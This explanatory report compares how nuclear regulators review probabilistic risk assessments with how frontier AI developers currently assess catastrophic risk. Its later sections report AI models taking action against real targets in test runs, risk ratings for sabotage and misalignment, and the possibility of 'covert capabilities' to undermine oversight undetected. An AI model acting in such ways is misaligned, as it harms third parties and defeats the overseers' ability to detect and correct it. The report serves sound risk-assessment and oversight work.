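# Reviewing frontier AI developers' risk models with methods from nuclear safety regulation

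## How nuclear regulators decide whether a plant's risk model can be relied on

Companies that run nuclear power plants calculate how likely a severe accident is, and government regulators use those figures when they decide what a plant may do. The companies also gain the most from a low estimate. Over about fifty years, regulators and the industry, above all in the United States, have built a system for judging when such a calculation deserves trust. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) now publish their own assessments of the catastrophic harm their systems could cause. Anyone who has to judge those assessments faces the same problem, with far fewer established methods for handling it.

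Four parts of the nuclear system could in principle have an AI counterpart. Professional engineering societies publish a consensus standard that lists what a sound risk model must contain. In a peer review, analysts who did not build the model check it against that standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has its own risk models of the plants it oversees, which its staff can run to test an operator's risk estimate. Finally, configuration control procedures keep a risk model consistent with the plant as it changes.

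### What a probabilistic risk assessment contains

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the ways a plant can cause harm and estimates how often each would happen and how bad it would be. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid, that will end in harm unless something stops it. An event tree traces what could follow. Each branching point represents a safety function that either works or fails, and each path ends at an end state, such as a safe shutdown or damage to the reactor core. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the branches along it.

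For example, when a plant loses power from the grid, the reactor shuts down at once, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and pumps must keep water over it. Suppose this happens once in twenty years, or 0.05 times per reactor-year. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Two diesel generators should then start and power the electric cooling pumps. If neither does, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for some hours, until its control batteries run down, and the operators have that long to restore power.

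A fault tree supplies the probability at a branching point. It works backwards from a failure, here the loss of both generators, to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Suppose each generator fails 3 percent of the times the plant needs it. If the two failed independently, the probability of losing both would be 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But one contaminated batch of fuel could stop both, so the analyst adds 0.0011 for such shared causes, bringing the total to 0.002.

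| Generators | Cooling | Power back in time | End state | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Electric pumps work | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 (nearly all cases) |
| Work | Electric pumps fail (0.00002) | No effect | Core damage | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both fail (0.002) | Steam-driven pump works (0.95) | Yes (0.9) | Safe | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail (0.002) | Steam-driven pump works (0.95) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
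| Both fail (0.002) | Steam-driven pump fails (0.05) | Too late | Core damage | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three paths to core damage add up to 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or roughly one accident in 65,000 years of operation. An analyst who forgot the shared causes but got every other number right would get about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, less than half as much.

A real PRA repeats this for each initiating event it covers, and adding up the frequencies of all the core-damage paths gives the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) counts an accident as core damage only if water no longer covers the core, the core heats up to the point of severe fuel damage, and enough fuel is involved to affect people's health off site if it escaped. Analysts call the part of a PRA that estimates this frequency Level 1.

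Level 2 follows the accident into the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material in. Its main result is the large early release frequency, which is how often radioactivity would escape quickly and unhindered, before evacuation or other emergency measures could take effect. If the containment failed early in 5 percent of the core-damage accidents above, that frequency would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Level 3 estimates the harm to the public in radiation doses, illness and deaths. American reviews of operating plants usually stop before Level 3, because the NRC accepts core damage frequency as a stand-in for the risk of later cancer deaths and large early release frequency as one for the risk of early deaths.

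### From the Reactor Safety Study to Regulatory Guide 1.200

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) dates from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which a team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen used event trees and fault trees to estimate accident frequencies at American reactors. In a 1995 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) committed itself to using PRA more widely, as far as methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the agency's older deterministic approach, which requires a plant to withstand a fixed set of accidents whatever their probability. The policy did not specify which PRAs were good enough to use, so the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 in February 2004. It revised the guide in 2007, 2009 and December 2020, according to its list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, which as of August 2025 gave the 2020 text, Revision 3, as the latest. Staff had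 prepared *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022) as a possible fourth revision, but it had no official standing.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of reactor licensing that would rely more on risk information. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes one proposed amendment that would let operators cite quantitative risk results to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. If the NRC adopts it, the quality of the underlying risk model will matter more.

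### What makes a base model acceptable

Regulatory Guide 1.200 deals with the base PRA, the standing model of a plant from which an operator derives results for particular requests. The guide offers NRC staff an alternative to examining every such model in depth, based on the NRC's own position on what a PRA must contain, a consensus standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, and a peer review against that standard. The NRC endorses the standard with written exceptions, so it keeps the final say. Once an operator has satisfied all three, NRC staff can concentrate on the model's key assumptions and the weak points that the peer reviewers found.

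The regulator still has to examine assumptions because the standard specifies what a PRA must include but leaves much of the method to the analyst. Two competent teams can meet every requirement and still report different totals because they model the behaviour of plant staff in a blackout differently. The NRC calls an assumption "key" if it could change the results enough to influence the decision. For each key assumption, the operator supplies a sensitivity study, which recalculates the result under another reasonable assumption. If the model does not meet a requirement in the standard, the operator must show that the gap has essentially no effect on the accident sequences that matter to the decision. The guide defines significant sequences as the largest contributors that together make up 95 percent of the frequency for a group of hazards, plus any other sequence that contributes more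 than 1 percent on its own.

NRC staff can still audit a model, and the agency reserves a deeper review for novel methods, unusual requests and some applications for new plants. Nearly every method for estimating catastrophic risk from AI is novel, so an AI regulator that followed the guide faithfully would start with the deeper review and would have to justify moving to the lighter one later.

The NRC judges the base PRA on its scope, technical elements, level of detail and match to the plant.

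The scope of a plant's risk model covers the measures of risk, the plant's operating states (full power, low power, shutdown) and the causes of initiating events, which include equipment failures, internal fires and floods, earthquakes, high winds and external floods. Analysts may leave out detailed modelling of a hazard if, for example, a demonstrably cautious calculation puts its core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year. The model includes human errors, but the NRC deliberately excludes sabotage and other malicious acts. This is a serious gap when applying the approach to AI, because much of the harm that developers worry about starts with someone who intends it.

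The technical elements are the analyses without which a PRA is incomplete. Level 1 has seven, and the grid-failure example contains all of them in miniature:

- Initiating event analysis finds occurrences such as the loss of the grid and groups those that call for a similar response.
- Success criteria analysis fixes the minimum that has to work, for instance one generator out of two.
- Accident sequence analysis produces the event trees.
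- Systems analysis produces the fault trees.
- Parameter estimation turns operating records, from the plant itself and from the wider industry, into figures like the 3 percent.
- Human reliability analysis does the equivalent for people, including the operators who have to get the power back.
- Quantification combines everything into a core damage frequency.

The level of detail can vary from one PRA to another, but the model must be detailed enough to capture dependencies, meaning the ways in which one failure causes another or several systems rely on the same support. A coarser model with a single box for "emergency power" could still give the right answer, but nobody could check whether its author had considered shared causes of failure such as contaminated fuel.

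The model has to represent the plant as built and as operated, which may differ from the drawings. Analysts therefore walk through the plant to check that the documents are accurate, and the operator updates the model as equipment and procedures change and operating experience accumulates.

### Adequate for which decision

A base PRA can do well on all four counts and still be unsuitable for a particular request. For instance, base models normally leave out pipe failures. This is harmless for many purposes, but the NRC points out that an operator who wants to change how it inspects pipes needs a model that includes them. Other requests may need only part of the base model. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* gives the example of a plant that wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer. Ranking all of a plant's equipment by its importance to safety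 may need the whole model. Adequacy, which the NRC now calls "acceptability", therefore depends on the decision the model is used for, so no single certification can cover every use.

The companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018), describes how the agency uses calculated risk when an operator asks to change a plant's licence requirements. If the calculated increase in core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the NRC will consider the request without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency. If the increase is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, it will consider the request only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. If the increase is above 10⁻⁵, it would not normally consider the request. Each limit for large early release frequency is ten times lower.

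Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the plant in the example asks to allow longer generator repairs while the reactor runs, and that this raises each generator's chance of being unavailable from 3 to 4 percent. The probability of losing both generators rises from 0.0020 to 0.0027, and core damage frequency rises by about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This increase falls in the middle band, so the NRC could consider the request if the plant's total core damage frequency is low enough. But the model assumes that operators fail to restore power in time in one case in ten. If that figure were three in ten, the increase would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is over the upper limit. A reviewer could check every fault tree, find no mistake, and still miss that the result depends on this assumption.

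The NRC treats the limits as guides. It compares them with mean values, describes the lines between the bands as intentionally blurry, and examines a request more closely the nearer its result is to one of those lines. It is stricter when operators approve changes themselves under an earlier permission. In those cases, a result over the limit counts as a failure, and the operator has to bring the case to the agency.

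A probabilistic risk assessment can account for some kinds of uncertainty better than others. Analysts can handle parameter uncertainty, such as doubt over a pump's failure rate, by replacing the single value with a probability distribution and carrying it through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree on how to represent something, such as how people behave in an emergency. Sensitivity studies can at least show how much the choice of model affects the result. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that its size is difficult and perhaps impossible to determine. Some omissions cannot yet be fixed. For example, no accepted method captures how the quality of a plant's organisation affects its risk.

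For this reason the PRA result is only one input to the decision. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174 a change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and come with monitoring of its effects. Safety margins are the room between what the plant can withstand and what the safety analysis expects it to face. Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to disaster. The NRC counts four layers:

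1. a robust design that makes initiating events rare;
2. systems that prevent core damage when one occurs;
3. a containment that holds the radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway;
4. protection of the public through siting, shelter and evacuation.

These layers are there partly to protect against failures that nobody has foreseen. An operator cannot use the PRA alone to argue that a change keeps the layers in balance, because the PRA leaves those failures out. In the generator case, staff would want to know how much the plant would depend on the one remaining generator, however small the calculated increase in risk.

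The NRC writes that, in theory, it could have allowed larger increases in risk and dropped requirements that were not needed for adequate protection of the public, if they did little to reduce risk or cost more than they were worth. It decided against this because the risk estimates were uncertain and because new safety issues were still being discovered in an industry it regarded as mature.

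## What review achieved in nuclear power and what it left uncertain

Reviewers of nuclear risk models have repeatedly found mistakes in the models and weak points in the plants. There is much less evidence that a review can confirm that a calculated accident frequency is correct.

### The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study

When the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, it announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, later told Congress that Congressman Morris Udall had written to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Some members had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others had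 taken no part in the dispute.

After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Some of the study's choices made the risk look larger than it was, such as giving no credit for plant staff improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other choices made the risk look smaller, such as a weak treatment of shared causes of failure. The group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk. Because the errors ran in both directions, correcting one would not have shown whether the total was closer to the truth.

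The group nevertheless judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and urged the NRC to use them more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could establish.

In 1978, the operating record was far too short to confirm the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If no core melt happens in N reactor-years, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above roughly 3/N. For 300 reactor-years that is 10⁻², or one core melt per hundred reactor-years, which is 200 times the study's estimate. Confirming the estimate from operating experience alone would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt.

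In January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's conclusions. Hendrie told Congress that the agency withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. NRC staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, though they could still use them to compare designs or requirements. The NRC also admitted that the study's peer review had been inadequate. In 1989 the NRC appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the methods and conclusions of a later study of severe accidents.

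The Lewis group also complained that the NRC had neglected the most useful part of the study. The study had identified small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human errors as important contributors to risk, but the agency's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect this. In January 1979, the NRC disowned the study's overall risk figure. In March, six months after the group reported, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The study had correctly identified this kind of accident as important.

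### The plant-by-plant studies of the 1990s

In November 1988 the NRC asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It received 75 of these studies, called Individual Plant Examinations, covering 108 reactors. The operators used PRA but had no common standard. Some defined core damage by the water level in the reactor vessel, and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal tubes around the fuel.

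The results varied widely, even among similar plants. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, a draft summary from 1996, gives core damage frequencies for one group of six older boiling-water reactors that differ by a factor of about twelve, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The NRC attributed such differences to plant design (especially supporting systems such as cooling water and electrical power), modelling assumptions and input data. The totals alone do not show how much each contributed, but two kinds of comparison give some idea.

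*Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, compared different analysts' estimates of how often operators would fail to lower the pressure in a boiling-water reactor so that low-pressure pumps could inject water. Excluding the extremes, the estimates still differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. Much of this variation had a reasonable explanation. At one plant, for instance, a low value applied to an accident in which the operators had up to four hours to act. But the lowest value, from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, resulted directly from the method its analysts had chosen. Closer agreement would not have settled the matter because, as Camp and colleagues put it, "consistency does not necessarily imply validity." If every analyst assumes that their own plant is average, the estimates will agree whether or not they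 are right.

The other comparison is between plants of the same design. David Lochbaum was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC. In *Failing the Grade*, Lochbaum (2000) compared Callaway in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, which were built from the same blueprints. According to the plants' own models, a flood in the same electrical equipment room was ten times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway, and a small pipe break was twenty times more likely to. The pipe break ranked fifth among the causes of core damage at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek. Another pair, Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee, shared an owner as well as a design. Watts Bar's calculated accident frequency was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, and fell to twice Sequoyah's after some recalculation.

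Plants with the same blueprints can differ in procedures and later modifications, so part of these gaps may be real. Lochbaum also chose the pairs to make a point, and they are probably not typical. Even so, a factor of twenty between near-identical plants is hard to explain without differences in modelling. Kukielka and Jebsen (1997), two engineers who commented on the NRC's draft, agreed in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol.1, Draft* that the results reflected analysts' differing views and methods as well as differences between plants.

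The NRC also let each operator decide what counted as a "vulnerability". About a quarter of them used the NRC's objectives, sometimes modified, which included a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar used a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times as high. The NRC could not identify any explicit criterion for about 30 percent of plants. Operators declared a vulnerability at only about a fifth of plants.

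Yet nearly all the operators found something worth improving. They considered new connections between electrical supplies, portable power for battery chargers, and better training in lowering reactor pressure. The NRC concluded that the resulting changes had made the industry safer and might not have happened without the studies. An operator that reported no "vulnerabilities" because it chose a lenient threshold could still learn which equipment to fix.

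These studies left out fires, which are harder to model. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that a fire does not fit neatly into a tree of yes-or-no branches, because it can be large or small and staff can put it out early or late. Analysts also have to work out which cables run through each room. From 2004 the NRC allowed operators to replace its older fire rules with risk-informed ones, which in practice required a fire PRA. The operators of nearly half the country's reactors chose to switch, and the NRC had to stagger their applications because it could not review them all at once. An AI regulator that asked every developer for a new kind of risk model by the same date could run into the same problem.

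### Predicted and observed accidents

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for a crude, illustrative check on the predictions. Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three cores were damaged at Fukushima, which brings the total to five. Counting accidents gives a rate of 3 / 20,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and counting cores gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

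By comparison, the average frequency in the NRC's group of older boiling-water reactors was 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows what to expect at that frequency and at two higher ones, assuming accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

| Assumed average frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 8% |
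| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32% |

Three accidents would be very surprising if the worldwide average were 2 × 10⁻⁵, but not if it were 10⁻⁴.

Defenders of the predictions object that this comparison groups unlike accidents and reactors. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with no Western counterpart. A tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, and the Individual Plant Examinations covered only events that began inside the plant, so their totals exclude accidents of that kind. Operators also made changes after each accident, so the historical average may overstate today's risk. If the comparison includes only American reactors, there has been one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one accident is about 10 percent, so the one accident is only weak evidence against the prediction.

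Critics can answer that the prediction will always look good if analysts leave out every accident whose cause was missing from the model. They can also point to older accidents in which some fuel melted, such as the one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, which would raise the count. The worldwide record is good evidence that the average is higher than 2 × 10⁻⁵ when all causes are included, but it cannot show whether the figure for any particular plant is right.

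### The dispute over whether review can validate the number

Critics argue that a model can pass review and still omit the failures that matter most. Lochbaum pointed out that the models assumed plants had no design errors, although operators had reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. When the NRC's chairman asked about this in 1999, the agency's head of research, Ashok Thadani, called it a recognised weakness and explained that a design error is either present or absent, so analysts cannot treat it like a random breakdown. Flaws in AI safeguards can be similar. If one particular way of phrasing a request always gets past a filter, the filter's average failure rate is a poor guide to how it will perform once attackers discover that phrasing.

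The critics also charge that analysts can adjust a model until it gives an acceptable answer. In Lochbaum's clearest example, a risk analysis for the NRC assumed that workers at Susquehanna would start restoring cooling to the used fuel pool as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Lochbaum and another engineer pointed out that the workers had no instruments for measuring the temperature. By Lochbaum's account, the NRC kept the assumption anyway, and the assumption lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least ten. Lochbaum was a party to the dispute, but if his account is accurate, the reviewers had the right information and the number still did not change.

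All these cases date from before 2004, when the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200. They are a good argument for a common standard and for making operators justify their key assumptions, but they do not show how well the later system works.

Some defenders of the early figures argued that they were about right. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and argued that the 1975 estimates were too low by a factor of four at most, and were more likely too high. Lewis was less certain. On *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he agreed with an interviewer that the study's results might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

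Two industry analysts, Gaertner and True, reported in *Safety Benefits of Risk Assessment at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2001) that calculated risk had fallen threefold in a decade. That is weak evidence on its own, because calculated risk can fall when analysts adopt more favourable assumptions, even if the plant has not improved. They also reported fewer emergency shutdowns and fewer challenges to safety systems. These trends are more persuasive because they do not depend on the risk models, although other things besides PRA also changed in those years.

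The defence is stronger when it does not rely on the total. The Reactor Safety Study traced the largest part of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with in the affected reactors. That repair was worth making whether the true frequency of core melts was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³.

### What this implies for reviewing AI risk models

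An AI review should therefore put most of its effort into finding defects and comparing options, and rely least on the estimate of total risk. Developers have almost no records of catastrophic failures to check that estimate against, so it will usually be further removed from experience than reactor estimates were in 1978.

Comparisons between options are more reliable than estimates of total risk because errors that affect both options equally cancel out. Suppose a developer expects 40 serious attempts a year to use its model in a cyberattack. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success under one safeguard and a 0.5 percent chance under another, which gives 0.4 and 0.2 successful attacks a year. If there are really 400 attempts, both totals are ten times too low, but the second safeguard still has half the risk of the first. The ranking could reverse, however, if attackers learn to get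 around the second safeguard more easily than the first. A reviewer assessing a comparison should therefore look first for errors that affect one option more than the other.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable than comparisons within one developer's model. The analyses of Callaway and Wolf Creek differed on which accidents mattered most, although the two plants' designs were far more alike than two companies' AI systems are likely to be. At a minimum, the reviewing body would have to define which harms every developer counts and set the threshold for a serious weakness, because nuclear operators that set their own thresholds in the 1990s chose very different ones. It should also ask each developer what it changed as a result of its analysis. A high total risk estimate could still be a reason to examine a system more closely, but the nuclear record gives little support for approving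 a system because its estimate is low.

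## The risk estimates that frontier AI developers produce today

A reviewer of a frontier AI developer's risk estimate today would usually receive a long written argument that ends in a phrase such as "very low", whereas an NRC reviewer can examine a working risk model that gives a frequency for every significant accident sequence.

### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models create. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a developer that signs the Code has to model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability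 and severity. The estimate may be qualitative, so a word such as "moderate" is enough. The Code also calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", but does not specify which methods qualify. In the nuclear system, the consensus standard and the NRC's endorsement of it largely determine which methods qualify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law specifies the size of the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but sets no limit on its probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as requiring measurable thresholds that trigger mitigation, but those thresholds concern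 what a model can do, and each developer sets its own. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents, but it does not require a probability either.

Company policies also contain few numbers. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the cyber thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. Most use terms such as "meaningful uplift" to describe a capability that would call for stronger safeguards. (Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI.) Google DeepMind's threshold mentions "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount. A few thresholds contain figures, but none of the figures is a probability of harm. Magic, which builds coding models, includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker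 to find new software flaws. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once proposed a threshold based on doubling an attacker's productivity, but later dropped it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, the version that took effect in July) to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards in place. It must also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy does not require a numerical estimate of that risk. It uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A regulator could therefore receive two assessments from the same company in which different harms count as catastrophic.

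### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under this policy, rated four threats. A second report followed in August. The August ratings below come from a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
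| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The commentary treats the rating for automated research as unchanged, although the rating in the February report was "very low". Anthropic also revised its February rating for known weapons to "low" after discovering that its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap. Cyberattacks have no rating because they are not among the threats in Anthropic's policy, although the EU Code lists them.

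Much of the evidence behind these ratings is numerical. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with internet access but no Claude model scored an average of 25 percent, and those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. This was about 2.5 times as much, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Every plan still contained critical errors. The report describes the real-world risk only in words. Anthropic explains that trial results are hard to translate into real-world risk because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

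The August report comes closer to a PRA in its treatment of misalignment, which roughly means AI behaviour that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the August report's argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones. For each kind, it multiplies the probability of misalignment by the harm expected if it occurs and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

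This has the same form as the calculation for a path through an event tree, but Anthropic rates each factor in words, and there is no rule for multiplying words. If all three factors are "low", the product is one in a thousand if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in a hundred.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims also depend on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being caught. A PRA analyst would treat an error in this premise as a shared cause of failure, like the contaminated fuel that stops both generators, and would recalculate the total without the premise.

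A verbal scale can miss changes in risk, as the history of the misalignment rating shows. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "Very low, but higher than for previous models." The main label stayed the same even though the risk had gone up. In August the label changed to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the most prominent case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested several models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. The models took action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs.

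Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz noticed that "very low" does not fit the rest of the report, which rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low".

Some developers also write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A PRA, which traces the chain of events from cause to harm, can supply evidence for a claim in a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to use safety cases by 2025, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026. Google DeepMind's closest counterpart to Anthropic's risk reports has been the kind of document it issued with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which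 assesses whether the model has reached the company's "critical capability levels". Because this assessment covers what one model can do, a reviewer would still have to work out how likely harm is.

### Methods that produce a number

Most of the work on quantified risk models for AI comes from outside the large developers. The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

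1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a hacking test.
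5. Ask experts how each factor would change at a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of total harm.

The first two factors correspond to the initiating event frequency in a nuclear PRA, and the success probability corresponds to the product of the branch probabilities along a path. As an illustration, suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three stages, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The baseline is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year. Now suppose AI brings in ten more groups, lets each group make six attempts a year, raises the success probability of the last stage from 0.25 to 0.4 and increases the damage per success to $2.5 million. The total becomes 60 × 6 × 0.08 × $2.5 million = $72 million a year, which is 3.6 times the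 baseline even though no single factor has doubled.

Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible totals, which a developer could use to estimate, for instance, a 10 percent chance of damage above $200 million. Murray and colleagues have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks, and their results depend heavily on expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper that builds on the method, proposes misuse thresholds based on expected harm. Expected harm depends on how a developer releases a model as well as on what the model can do.

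*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less precise method with wider coverage. The assessor examines a system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools for hazards, and traces how each hazard could lead to harm. The assessor then assigns each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the reasoning. The bands span orders of magnitude because there is too little data for finer ones. To estimate likelihood, the assessor multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

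With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01, the result is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which would fall in a band from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. An assessor who thought misuse three times as likely would get 9 × 10⁻⁴, in the same band. With broad bands, assessors can therefore disagree considerably and still report the same result. But a safeguard that halved the risk would often leave it in the same band, so real improvements can be missed. This is a serious drawback if risk models are most dependable for comparing safeguards.

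Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, in which each node represents a variable and the links show which variables depend on which. Analysts set the initial probabilities from data and expert opinion, and the network updates them when new evidence arrives. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. A campaign succeeds 10 percent of the time if the model is that good and 2 percent if it is not, so the overall chance of success is 4.4 percent. The model then passes a test that expert-level models pass 80 percent of the time and weaker ones 20 percent. The chance that it is expert-level rises to 63 percent, and the chance of a successful campaign rises to 7.1 percent. A reviewer can see how much the test result changed the estimate.

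Such networks handle dependencies better than simple multiplication, but the number of probabilities they need grows quickly. A yes-or-no node that depends on five other yes-or-no nodes needs 32 probabilities, and someone has to justify each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists both the number of probabilities and the computing burden as limits on scale. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to address narrow questions. Their own case study is on phishing and does not propose a definitive threshold.

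### Whether a verbal rating can be reviewed

A nuclear reviewer needs numbers at almost every stage, from identifying the significant accident sequences to comparing a change in risk with the NRC's limits, and cannot do this work with a verbal estimate such as "very low".

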